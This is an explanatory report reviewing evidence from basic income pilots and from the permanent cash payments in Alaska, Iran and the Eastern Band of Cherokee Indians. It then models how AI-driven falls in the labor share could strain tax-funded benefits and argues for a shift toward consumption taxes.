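*The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect on language, self-control, behavior or brain activity when the children were four. Early results had suggested a difference in infants' brain activity, but *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity* (Troller-Renfree and colleagues, 2026) found none on its main measure at age four.

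The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations, or three points on a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so it could miss smaller gains. Effects might also appear later, as they have in studies of tax credits and food aid for older children, although those programs required parents to work or restricted what they could buy. The trial's plan in the AEA RCT Registry includes further assessments at ages six and eight.

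### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, runs the longest of these trials in rural Kenya. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* describes how 295 villages were divided at random into four groups. In 44 villages every adult receives about $0.75 a day for 12 years, and in 80 villages adults received the same amount for two years. Adults in another 71 received a lump sum equal in value to the two years of payments, and the remaining 100 villages got nothing. Unlike the American and European pilots, this one pays every adult in a community, so researchers can see how the local economy changes.

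*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of the villages after nearly two years. The 12-year villages had 25 percent more non-farm businesses than the villages that received no payments, and those businesses' revenue after costs had nearly doubled. Total hours of work didn't change, but people moved from wage work on farms to working for themselves. Consumption rose by 5 percent, mostly on food, and reports of depression fell substantially. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, but the team announced its main outcomes in advance, which makes selective reporting less likely.

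| | Work | Spending | Health and well-being | Job search | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | Participation down 4.1 points; 1–2 fewer hours a week | Up in most categories, mainly everyday goods and services | Well-being better in year one only; few health effects | More people applied, but to fewer jobs | No change in time spent on childcare |
| Germany | No clear change in employment; 1.3 fewer hours a week, possibly chance | A third saved, 7–8% given away | Large, lasting gains in mental health; more sleep | Fewer applications and less time searching | Recipients lived alone at the start |
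| Finland | No change in year one; about 6 more days in year two | Not measured | Higher life satisfaction, with few replies | Use of employment services stayed high | Not measured |
| Baby's First Years | No clear change for mothers | More on children, little change elsewhere | No clear change for mothers | Not reported | No clear effect on development at age four |
| Kenya, 12-year payments | Same total hours; more self-employment | Up 5%, mostly food | Less depression | Not reported | No measurable gain in growth |

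### Pooling the American pilots

Most American pilots were much smaller. Corinth and Mayhew found 30 that assigned payments at random and published employment results. The effects on employment ranged from a fall of 18.9 percentage points to a rise of 20, and averaged a rise of 0.8. Among the four pilots with more than 500 recipients, the average effect was a fall of 3.2 points.

The range is so wide because half of these pilots paid 151 people or fewer. When about half the participants have jobs, a trial of that size has a margin of error of roughly 11 points on employment. Dropouts make this worse, since the average pilot that reported them lost 37 percent of its participants. The large pilots are more precise, but the one in Los Angeles, with 3,202 recipients, lost more than half of its sample. Without it, the other three large pilots still average a fall of about 3 points.

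The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income and funded some early pilots, came to the opposite conclusion. Its *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a review of more than 40 pilots, argues that cash strengthens employment and reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of programs. But this count gives a noisy pilot of 100 people the same weight as a pilot of 1,000. The review also includes pilots without random assignment, and many pilots began while the country was recovering from the pandemic, when employment would have risen anyway.

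Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors work requirements, so neither side is neutral. The larger randomized trials are still better evidence than a tally of all programs. They suggest that payments of $400 to $1,000 a month to poor Americans reduce employment by between zero and five percentage points.

### Why the results differ

Across the American pilots, Corinth and Mayhew found no link between a payment's share of household income and its effect on employment. Baby's First Years fits the idea that larger payments reduce work more, since it paid a third as much as OpenResearch and found no clear effect on work. But in Compton, California, employment fell by roughly five points, even though the average payment was about $450 a month.

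Household size may matter more. Bohmann and colleagues point out that the average OpenResearch household had three members, while each German recipient lived alone at the start and could decide how to use the whole payment. Germans also had nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net, so they may have been freer to save the money or spend it on changes they wanted. Recruitment could also have played a part, since the Germans had answered a public call for a basic income trial and about half of them supported the policy. Control group members knew they had missed out on €1,200 a month, but Bohmann and colleagues checked for disappointment and think it an unlikely explanation.

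The poorest recipients tend to gain the most in health. TIME (2026) reported that infant deaths fell by 48 percent in households in rural Kenya that received GiveDirectly's cash. A mother there may be unable to afford transport to a hospital. In the United States, Medicaid covers many births to poor mothers, so an extra $333 a month is less likely to determine whether a baby gets medical care.

The pandemic also made the American results harder to interpret, because the government was sending money to the control groups too. In 2021 a family with a child under six could receive up to $3,600 through the expanded child tax credit, nearly as much as the $3,996 a year that mothers in the higher-payment group of Baby's First Years received. Star Tribune's *Does extra pay help poor families* reports that experts see the pandemic and the small payments as possible reasons for the trial's weak results.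 Vivalt and colleagues gave most weight to data from 2022 and 2023, after the worst disruption, but inflation had reduced the value of OpenResearch's $1,000 payments by about 15 percent by the end of the study.

### Taxes that nobody in a pilot pays

OpenResearch gave 1,000 people $12,000 a year each, or $12 million a year in total. Paying the same to all 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. If taxable income averages $60,000 per adult, funding this would take a 20 percent flat tax on top of existing taxes.

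Funding a $12,000 annual basic income with a 20 percent tax on earnings would change the incentives that the pilots tested. Someone who earns $30,000 would pay $6,000 more in tax, so they would gain only half the amount tested and have less reason to cut their hours. But they would also keep 20 cents less of each additional dollar they earned, which would make work less rewarding. Someone who earns $90,000 would pay $18,000 and be $6,000 a year worse off. No pilot measures how people who would lose money overall respond, even though they would supply most of the funding.

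The 1970s experiments give a rough estimate of how a tax to fund a basic income would affect hours worked, which the pilots did not measure. With income held constant, a 10 percent lower take-home wage reduced men's hours by about 1 percent. If a worker now keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar, a 20-point tax would reduce that to 60 cents, a cut of a quarter, which implies about 2.5 percent fewer hours. The effect is small, but it would apply to most of the workforce instead of a few thousand families. A different tax, such as one on capital or land, would have other effects that these pilots can't measure either.

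### Prices and wages when everyone is paid

A thousand recipients scattered across 19 counties can't noticeably raise rents or grocery prices. If everybody received a UBI, shops and landlords might charge more. Employers might have to offer higher wages to people who needed the job less, or they could offer lower wages because people might accept worse-paid jobs they liked.

The best evidence on how cash payments affect a whole local economy comes from an earlier GiveDirectly program in Kenya, which Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer, Edward Miguel, Paul Niehaus and Michael Walker studied. The charity gave a one-time $1,000 to about 10,500 poor households. The researchers randomly varied how many villages in each area received the money, so they could compare areas that got a lot of cash with areas that got little. At its peak, the money came to about 15 percent of the local economy. GiveDirectly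 puts the gain to the local economy at 2.5 times the value of the payments. Prices rose by only about 0.1 percent on average. Neighbors who received nothing also spent more, because they sold more goods or earned more.

Local shops and workshops could meet the new demand at little extra cost because they had spare capacity, such as shopkeepers waiting for customers. Whether a national UBI would have the same effect depends on how much slack the economy has. The money in Kenya also came from donors abroad, so nobody nearby had to spend less to pay for it. A tax-funded UBI would take roughly as much spending power from some people as it gave to others, so it would raise total demand by far less than 2.5 times the payments.

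In GiveDirectly's long-term trial, Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in consumer prices, although they could not measure prices precisely. The reported value of villagers' land, however, rose by more than the cash they had received. Improvements to buildings explain some of this, and people may also have thought that villages with a basic income were better places to live. A national payment would not make one town more attractive than another in that way, but landlords in popular cities, where land is scarce, could still capture part of it through higher rents. Housing might remain expensive even if AI made most manufactured goods cheap.

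Wages in and around the Kenyan villages also rose, because fewer villagers wanted farm jobs. Total employment in those jobs didn't fall, probably because workers from villages without the payments took them. A country that paid everyone would have no such villages, although employers could recruit immigrants or buy machines.

### Payments that people expect to last

OpenResearch told participants repeatedly that the money would stop after three years. For the woman laid off at 40, three years of payments would cover only a small part of the 21 years between the end of her unemployment pay and the start of her pension. Giving up her job search, retraining slowly or moving to a cheaper town would be reasonable if the payments were guaranteed for life, but unwise if they lasted only three years.

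The Kenyan trial directly tests how much expecting future payments matters. When Banerjee and colleagues surveyed the villages, adults on the 12-year and two-year plans had received about the same amount, but only the 12-year group expected much more. Villages on the 12-year plan had more businesses and higher revenues, while people on the two-year plan seem to have consumed more of the money. Chance could explain these differences, but they fit the idea that people invest more when they know further payments will come.

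In rich countries, a longer guarantee might instead reduce work. The effects on income in the OpenResearch trial grew over its three years, and families in Seattle and Denver who were given five years of payments cut their hours more than those given three. American lottery winners, whose gain is permanent if they don't waste it, earned about 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income, according to a study that Corinth and Mayhew cite. That is nearly twice the household response per dollar in the OpenResearch trial. But lottery players are not a random sample of the public, and many are richer than the people in basic income pilots.

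No short trial can show whether young people would stay in education longer if they were sure of an income for life. Work norms might change too, as perhaps happened in Dauphin, where people could see their neighbors working less. Recipients of a permanent program might also treat it much like a pilot if they doubted that it would survive the next election.

### Behavior when jobs are scarce

The pilots took place in economies that still needed workers. Low-wage Americans had plenty of vacancies to choose from in 2022 and 2023, and their pay was rising quickly. A recipient who quit could expect to find another job when the payments ended. In a lasting decline in demand for labor, a four-point fall in employment would be weak evidence about how willing people are to work. The job-search results would also mean less, because more applications from everyone would not create more vacancies.

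The German gains in well-being might not extend to people without jobs either. Recipients mostly kept their jobs, and Bohmann and colleagues think this probably helped, because a job also provides structure, company and a sense of purpose. They draw on Marie Jahoda, a psychologist who studied mass unemployment in Marienthal, Austria, in the 1930s. The trial excluded people on long-term unemployment benefits, so it can't show whether €1,200 a month would improve well-being as much for someone who had lost their job.

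Finland's trial comes closest to an economy with few jobs, since all its recipients were unemployed when it began. But Finnish unemployment fell from 8.6 percent in 2017 to 7.4 percent in 2018, and the payment was no larger than the benefit it replaced. A more useful trial would pay everyone in a place where a major employer had closed for good, and continue for at least a decade. Researchers could then see whether people moved away, started businesses, cared for relatives or withdrew from public life.

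## Permanent cash payments in Alaska, Iran and North Carolina

Three governments have paid nearly everyone in a state, country or tribe for more than a decade, with no end date. Alaska has sent its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribal nation in North Carolina, has shared casino profits among its members since 1996. Iran has made monthly payments to most of its population since the end of 2010. None of them set out to create a basic income. No residents paid a new income tax to fund the payments, so these programs, like the pilots, provide little evidence on how people respond to the taxes that fund a payment. They provide better evidence on how politics and inflation affect payments.

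### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska's legislators quickly spent the state's first large oil windfall, nearly $900 million. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. At least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties and lease income must go into the fund's principal, which the state can invest but cannot spend without another constitutional amendment. The fund's profits go into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by an ordinary vote.

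In 1980 Alaska's legislature decided to pay residents a dividend out of the profits, with more for people who had lived in the state longer. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down that plan in 1982 because it treated newcomers unequally, and the state paid everyone $1,000 instead. Anyone who has lived in Alaska for a full year can claim the dividend, including children, refugees and foreigners with permanent residence, unless they were in prison for a felony that year.

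A formula in state law then set the amount. The fund's managers add up its net income *Y* over the last five fiscal years and take 21 percent. Half of that goes to dividends, in equal shares for the *N* people who qualify:

$$D = \frac{0.5 \times 0.21 \times (Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3 + Y_4 + Y_5)}{N}$$

If the fund earned $5 billion every year and 600,000 people qualified, each would get $4,375. If it then earned nothing for a year, the dividend would drop by a fifth, to $3,500. Under this formula the dividend rose from $331 in 1984 to a peak of $2,072 in 2015.

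### Did Alaskans work less?

Because every Alaskan gets the dividend, researchers can't compare recipients with neighbors who don't get it. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. They chose the weights so that it matched Alaska's employment, age mix, schooling and industries from 1977 to 1981, then followed both until 2014.

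The share of people with jobs was 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in its synthetic control, with a margin of error from −3.0 to +3.3 points. The share working part-time was 1.8 points higher, a 17 percent increase, mostly among married women. Some of them probably cut their hours, while others may have started working part-time instead of not working.

Jones and Marinescu think the dividend discouraged some work, but that recipients' spending created jobs that made up for it. They calculated from studies of lottery winners that the extra income alone should have lowered employment by 1.7 percentage points, and from studies of local spending that the dividend should have raised it by 1.0 point. The net effect would be a fall of 0.7 points, well within their margin of error. They also found signs of reduced work in industries that sell mainly outside the state, and almost none in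 shops and services that depend on local customers. Feinberg and Kuehn compared Alaskans with each other, which left out the effect on the local economy, and found that people worked fewer hours when their dividends were larger.

This is good evidence that a small permanent payment doesn't cause people to leave work in large numbers, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. The data cover only five years before the first dividend, and Alaska was in an oil boom at the time. The payment was also small, at about $3,900 a year for an average family, compared with $12,000 a year for one person in the OpenResearch trial. The money came from oil and investments instead of taxes, so, like the donated cash in Kenya, it did more for the local economy than a tax-funded payment would.

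There is less evidence on well-being. In a 2017 survey, 40 percent of Alaskans said the dividend had made quite a bit or a great deal of difference to their lives over the past five years, and 20 percent said it had made none.

### The veto of 2016

In May 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and each Alaskan received $1,022. Walker said the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends, the Associated Press (2017) reported. One serving and two former legislators sued. Under the 1976 amendment, the fund's income goes to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". They argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the money should be transferred automatically and the governor could not veto it.

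The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this in August 2017. The state constitution forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted each year's legislature and governor to control spending. The judges found that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for money coming out. Justice Winfree (2017) wrote in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". The formula remained in state law, but lawmakers were free to ignore it, and they have set the amount themselves in budget negotiations since 2017, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024).

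| Year | Payment per person | Who decided | State election that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula | No |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto | Yes |
| 2017 | $1,100 | Legislature | No |
| 2021 | $1,114 | Legislature | No |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Legislature | Yes |
| 2023 | $1,312 | Legislature | No |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Legislature | Yes |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislature | No |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Legislature | Yes |

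Since 2020, Alaska lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). In 2022, 2024 and 2026 they added an "energy relief" payment to the ordinary dividend. The 2025 payment was the smallest in the program's history after inflation, according to local radio station KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The $1,000 that Alaskans received in 1982 would be worth about $3,300 in 2025 dollars.

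Alaska's Permanent Fund reached $91.9 billion in 2026 and sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue that lawmakers can spend as they choose, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Alaska has no personal income tax or statewide sales tax, so dividends compete with schools and health care for the same money. The 2025 dividend cost $685 million, or 18 percent of what the fund sent the state that fiscal year.

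Under the formula, the 2026 payment would have been about $3,900 and the state would have paid out some $1.8 billion more, according to Keithley (2026) in *The Friday column*. Keithley campaigns for larger dividends and regards the cut as a tax. A family of four received $10,800 less than under the formula. That is 27 percent of a $40,000 income but less than 3 percent of a $400,000 income, and few taxes fall so heavily on the poor. Lawmakers who support the smaller payment can answer that a full dividend would mean new taxes or cuts to services, which poor families also use. Governor Mike Dunleavy also proposed about $3,900 in 2025, but the legislature passed $1,000.

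Inflation can erode even the protected principal, so the state is supposed to add some of the fund's profits to it each year. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, the fund earned $8.2 billion but, for a second year, moved none of it into the principal, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). The money stays in the earnings reserve, where lawmakers can spend it.

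### Iran's payment in place of cheap bread and fuel

Iran used to keep the prices of bread and energy far below their cost, which helped rich households most because they used more energy. In December 2010 the government raised these prices by two to nine times and began depositing 455,000 rials a month per person into families' bank accounts, which bought about as much as $90 would in the United States. The government planned to fund the payments from the higher prices, but these brought in too little, so it also had to use other revenue.

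Rich and poor families in Iran could register for the payments on the same terms. In 2011 the payments reached more than 70 million people, most of the population, and came to 28 percent of median household income per person (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei 2018, *Cash transfers and labor supply*). Net of the increase in energy bills, they were worth 44.3 percent of income for the poorest fifth of households and 3.2 percent for the richest fifth. Relative to income, Iran's program was much larger than Alaska's has ever been.

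Many Iranians believed that the money made the poor lazy. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei tested this in two ways in *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?* (International Growth Centre, 2018). They first compared households that received the money from the start with the roughly 30 percent that registered too late for the first three months of payments. Over those months, work changed no differently in the two groups. They then followed the same families over time to see whether those for whom the payment was a larger share of income cut back more on work. The only clear effects were increases in work, mainly among women and the self-employed. Women may have used the money for childcare or transport, and the self-employed to expand their businesses. The researchers' working paper, *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply*, reports a fall in work only among young people with weak ties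 to the labor market.

These results are reassuring but cover a short period. Three months is little time for people to change how they work, and families who registered late may have differed from the rest. The United States tightened sanctions in 2012, which reduced the demand for labor and makes later years hard to interpret. Part of the money only made up for higher prices, though most families gained overall. Poor families seem to have eaten better. Mostafavi-Dehzooei, Salehi-Isfahani and Heshmatpour found in *Cash Transfers and Consumption of the Poor* that these families spent a larger share of their budget on food and ate more protein and vitamins.

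The government fixed the payment at 455,000 rials and did not raise it with prices. By 2017 consumer prices had risen to about 2.6 times their 2011 level, so the payment bought 38 percent as much. If household incomes had kept up with prices, the payment would have shrunk from 28 percent of median household income to about 11 percent. By 2021 prices were roughly eight times their 2011 level, and the payment had lost nearly nine-tenths of its value.

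In December 2017 President Hassan Rouhani tried to end Iran's cash payments in his budget for the following year. Parliament overruled him, and Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei think the plan may have helped set off that winter's street protests. By then inflation had already reduced the payment's purchasing power by more than 60 percent.

In May 2022, when the government withdrew subsidies for imported food, it replaced the old amount with 3 or 4 million rials a month for everyone outside the richest tenth. The new payment was seven to nine times the old one, but prices had risen nearly twelvefold since 2011, so it bought only 56 to 75 percent as much as the original had. Two years later, after prices had nearly doubled again, it bought about 30 to 40 percent as much.

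### Casino profits in North Carolina

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino on its reservation in 1996. Half of the tribe's casino money pays for services such as health care, education and housing, and the other half goes to enrolled members in equal shares, whatever they earn and wherever they live. Adults receive a payment each June and December and owe federal income tax on it. Children's shares go into a trust fund. According to Washington State University, the share was $6,000 per person in 2001 and has grown since.

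The best evidence on these payments comes from an unrelated survey of children's mental health. In 1993 researchers at Duke University began interviewing 1,420 children aged 9, 11 and 13 in western North Carolina, about 350 of them American Indian. When the casino opened, the researchers already had years of data on families who were about to receive money and on neighbors who were not.

*Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2008) used the children's ages to separate the effect of the money from other differences between Cherokee and non-Indian children. The youngest Cherokee children lived at home for six years of the payments, and the oldest for two. If the money mattered, the youngest should have gained the most relative to non-Indian children of the same age. Among families that had been poor, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling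 by age 21 and reduced the chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22 percent. Children from families that had never been poor gained no measurable schooling.

Part of the gain in high school graduation may come from the payment rules, which let members who finished high school collect their own share at 18 while the others had to wait until 21. But attendance also rose among younger children, by almost four days a quarter in families that had been poor, and a payment several years away is less likely to explain that.

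The payments in North Carolina raised household income by about $3,500 a year, or 15 percent. Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018) found in *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?* that parents did not work less and got along better with each other and with their children. The children had fewer emotional and behavioral problems and became more conscientious, and those who started with the most severe problems improved the most.

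At ages 25 and 30, people who had grown up with the payments reported about a third as many anxiety symptoms and half as many depression symptoms as their non-Indian peers. Copeland, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning*, found larger benefits among those whose families had received more money for longer, which is evidence that the money was the cause. But every recipient was Cherokee and almost nobody in the comparison group was, so other changes in the tribe could also explain the results. The casino also paid for new clinics and housing, although the tribe built most of these after the children in the survey had grown up. Each age group included only about 100 American Indian children.

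The benefits may extend to a third generation. Bruckner, Bustos and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes*, studied children whose mothers had grown up with the payments. Ten more years of payments in the mother's childhood was associated with third-grade scores about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, relative to the trend among non-Indian children. But the gap narrowed because other local children's scores fell, not because Cherokee children's scores rose, so the result holds only if Cherokee scores would also have fallen without the payments.

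The Baby's First Years trial gave poor mothers a similar sum, $333 a month, and found no clear effect on their children at age four. This is compatible with the Cherokee results. The Cherokee payments had no end date, and $3,500 in the late 1990s was worth about $5,400 when the trial began in 2018. The Cherokee children were also much older when researchers measured their gains, and some of the largest gains were in behavior and mental health rather than early development.

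In 2023 the tribe's elected council replaced a system of loans against future payments with monthly benefits. In March 2026 it approved a separate distribution from the tribe's cannabis business, as McKie (2026) reported in *Growing and growing*. A month later it let young members withdraw from their trust funds every year from age 18, instead of at five set ages. Members aged 18 or 19 must still finish school and take a financial course first, according to the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' *2026 EBCI Minors Trust Fund GenWell Program Summary* (2026).

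### Fixed sums, formulas and yearly decisions

Iran paid a fixed sum. Alaska set its payment by a formula and later by a yearly decision, while the Cherokee receive a share of profits. The table shows how the purchasing power of the payments changed in Iran and under both Alaskan arrangements.

| | Starting amount | Later amount | Later value, % of starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, fixed sum | 455,000 rials a month in 2011 | 455,000 rials a month in 2021 | about 12 |
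| Alaska, yearly decision | $2,072 in 2015 | $1,200 in 2026 | about 40 |
| Alaska, if lawmakers had followed the formula | $2,072 in 2015 | about $3,900 in 2026 | about 130 |

The Cherokee payments are not guaranteed to keep up with inflation either, because they depend on how well the casino does. The payment was $6,000 in 2001 and would have to be about $11,000 now to buy as much.

Indexing means raising a payment automatically in line with some measure, such as prices or wages. If a payment *B* rises at a rate *g* each year while prices rise at a rate *π*, its value after *n* years in today's money is

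$$V = B\left(\frac{1+g}{1+\pi}\right)^{n}$$

The woman laid off at 40 has to get through about 21 years between the end of her unemployment pay and age 62, when she can first claim her pension. Suppose she receives $1,000 a month at the start of that period and prices rise 3 percent a year.

| Payment rises with | Yearly rise | Monthly value after 21 years, in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | $538 |
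| Prices | 3% | $1,000 |
| Average wages, when workers are in demand | 4% | $1,225 |
| Average wages, when they are not | 2% | $815 |
| National income per person, in a fast-growing economy | 6% | $1,827 |

At ordinary American inflation rates, a fixed payment loses almost half its value before she reaches 62. Linking it to prices prevents that, but if AI made the country much richer, her payment would still buy only what $1,000 buys today while income per person rose by more than 80 percent. Linking it to wages, as New Zealand does with its pension, works well while wages are growing, but if wages fell, it would cut the payment when more people needed it.

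A payment linked to national income or investment profits would hold up better if income shifted from workers to owners of capital. But profits are unsteady, as Alaska's $331 dividend in 1984 shows, and someone with no other income can't wait five years for a recovery. A government could guarantee that the payment keeps up with prices and add a share of profits in good years. It would then need reserves or other taxes for the bad years.

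An index also has to bind the people who write the budget. Alaska's formula has been in state law throughout, but Keithley estimates that residents received less than a third of what it prescribed in 2026.

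## Paying for benefits when the wage bill shrinks

Alaska paid for its cash program with oil revenue, Iran by raising the price of underpriced fuel, and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians with casino revenue. Most governments rely on taxing wages, so when the wage bill (the total that employers pay their workers) falls, revenue falls just as more people need support.

### The pay-as-you-go identity

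A pay-as-you-go scheme has to collect as much each year as it pays out. If *L* people work for an average wage *w*, *N* people draw an average benefit *B*, and the contribution rate is *c*, then

$$c\,w\,L = B\,N, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{B}{w}\times\frac{N}{L}$$

The scheme needs a contribution rate equal to the average benefit divided by the average wage, multiplied by the number of recipients per worker. The table shows how that rate changes in a small scheme.

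| | Workers | Average wage | Recipients | Average benefit | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | $50,000 | 30 | $20,000 | 12% |
| 20 workers lose their jobs and claim nothing | 80 | $50,000 | 30 | $20,000 | 15% |
| 20 workers lose their jobs and claim benefits | 80 | $50,000 | 50 | $20,000 | 25% |
| Wages fall by a fifth | 100 | $40,000 | 30 | $20,000 | 15% |
| Wages and benefits fall by a fifth | 100 | $40,000 | 30 | $16,000 | 12% |

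Job losses strain the scheme most when the displaced workers claim benefits from it, because each of them stops paying in and starts taking out. If the government kept the contribution rate at 12 percent, the 50 recipients would get only $9,600 each. Raising the rate to 25 percent would make hiring people more expensive, while employers owe no contributions on machines. A reserve can postpone this choice for some years. Linking benefits to wages keeps the scheme in balance by making pensioners poorer.

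The identity does not include the size of the economy, so output could double and the scheme could still run short if the gains went to profits it does not tax.

### When income moves from workers to owners

Governments also tax profits and spending, and a richer economy brings in more of both. The budget as a whole may therefore do better than the part that depends on payroll. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, write the deficit, before interest on public debt, as

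$$b = s_E - \left(s_L\,\tau_L + s_K\,\tau_K + s_C\,\tau_C + \tilde{\tau}\right)$$

Every term is a share of value added, which is slightly smaller than GDP. Spending on public services such as health care and education is *s_E*, and private consumption, *s_C*, is everything that does not go to public services. The labor share is *s_L* and the capital share is *s_K*. The tax rates on labor income, capital income and private consumption are *τ_L*, *τ_K* and *τ_C*. The last term, *τ̃*, is all other taxes minus cash benefits and all other spending.

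Suppose a government takes 40 percent of labor income and 20 percent of capital income, and the labor share falls from 60 to 55 percent. The five points of income that shift from labor to capital used to bring in two points of revenue and now bring in one, so revenue falls by one point of value added. Revenue can still rise in dollars if the economy grows. If it grows from $100 billion to $112 billion, the two taxes raise $34.7 billion instead of $32 billion. That is an increase of 8.5 percent, which is enough if the government's costs grow more slowly than that, but not if they grow by 12 percent along with the economy.

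Bastani and colleagues applied the equation to the European Union, where the average tax rate in 2023 was 37 percent on labor income and 19.6 percent on capital income. In their main case, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services, and each newly automated task at first costs 20 percent less. The labor share falls by about 4.5 percentage points and the economy grows by at least 12 percent. They compared two policies. In one, health care, schools and other services grow as much as households would want if they paid the full cost. In the other, the government provides the same number of school places and hospital treatments as before.

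| Extra tasks that machines do, private sector / public services | Change in deficit if services grow with demand | Change in deficit if services stay the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0.5 points | +0.17 | −0.31 |
| 5 / 0 points | +0.83 | −1.29 |
| 5 / 2.5 points (main case) | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| 5 / 5 points | +0.92 | −1.78 |
| 10 / 5 points | +1.77 | −3.11 |
| 5 / 2.5 points, with no increase in capital | +0.47 | −0.34 |

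*Changes are in percentage points of value added.*

Growth pays for the services Europeans have now, but not the additional services they would want once they were richer. The rise of 0.87 points is about two-thirds of what the European Commission expects aging to add to public spending between 2022 and 2070. Nearly all of the rise comes from the shift toward lightly taxed capital income. Holding services fixed avoids the problem, but then private consumption grows by 17 percent while hospitals and schools don't grow. Services could grow by 7.3 percent without widening the deficit, compared with the 11.3 percent that households would want.

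Automating public services faster doesn't help the budget if services grow with demand. It makes them cheaper, but all the extra income goes to capital, and demand for services rises as the economy grows. The gap between the tax rates on labor and capital matters more. The deficit rises by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the rates are about 7 points apart, and by 1.43 points in Slovakia, where they are 29 points apart.

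These figures assume that pensions and other cash benefits, which cost 17.6 percent of the EU's value added, grow as fast as the economy. If benefits rose only with wages, spending on them would fall by 1.5 points of value added, more than enough to cancel the larger deficit. If they rose only with prices, it would fall by about 2 points. But wages rise by just 2.8 percent in the main case, so the government would balance its budget by letting pensioners fall far behind people who own shares.

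The model also assumes that everybody keeps working. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that job losses would cut tax receipts and raise benefit spending, so their estimates are probably too low for a country where many people permanently lose work. Even with full employment, how workers fare depends on investment. If the capital stock couldn't grow, displaced workers would crowd into the remaining tasks and wages would fall by 9 to 10 percent.

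### If the labor share holds up

The labor share may fall by much less than this. Bastani and colleagues cite estimates that the global corporate labor share fell by about five percentage points between 1975 and 2012. At the pace of recent decades, the fall in their main case would take 25 to 50 years. Growiec and colleagues argue that the fall reverses in two of their three scenarios, where some essential tasks still need people. A government could borrow to get through a temporary fall.

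A stable labor share would not guarantee a healthy budget, however. If AI makes private-sector workers more productive without replacing them, their wages rise, and hospitals and schools have to match those wages to keep their staff. Public services therefore cost more relative to everything else. Bastani and colleagues find that the deficit widens in this case even though labor's share has not changed. If AI instead helps teachers and doctors do more in the same time, the deficit shrinks.

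Nobody knows which of these will happen, so taxes that raise money either way have an advantage. A payroll contribution brings in less when income moves from workers to owners, while a tax on spending brings in about the same whoever receives the income, provided they spend it.

### Consumption taxes first

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend such a shift as part of a sequence of reforms. In their first stage, machines do a growing share of the work but people still do the consuming. In the second, AI systems also consume a growing share of output. They expect labor taxes to fail in the first stage and consumption taxes to fail in the second.

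To show why labor taxes fail, they calculate the most that any tax on wages could raise, as a share of output *Y*:

$$\frac{R_{max}}{Y} = \frac{s_L}{1+\varepsilon s_L}$$

Here *ε* measures how strongly people's hours respond to take-home pay. If it is 0.5, a 10 percent cut in take-home pay reduces hours by about 5 percent. At that value, taxes on wages could raise at most 46 percent of output if the labor share is 60 percent. If the labor share is 20 percent, they could raise at most 18 percent, and only at a tax rate of 91 percent. All American taxes together now raise about 25 percent of GDP.

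Their replacement is a tax on consumption, such as the value-added tax (VAT) that most rich countries already charge. A constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on the wealth people hold when it begins, both at the rate

$$\tau_L = \tau_{K0} = \frac{\tau_C}{1+\tau_C}$$

where *τ_C* is the tax as a percentage of the price before tax. A 25 percent consumption tax therefore matches a 20 percent tax on wages and a 20 percent levy on existing wealth. Someone who earns $50,000 and spends it all takes home $40,000 worth of goods either way. Someone who has $1 million in savings and spends it over the years gets $800,000 worth. A payroll contribution would have taken nothing from those savings.

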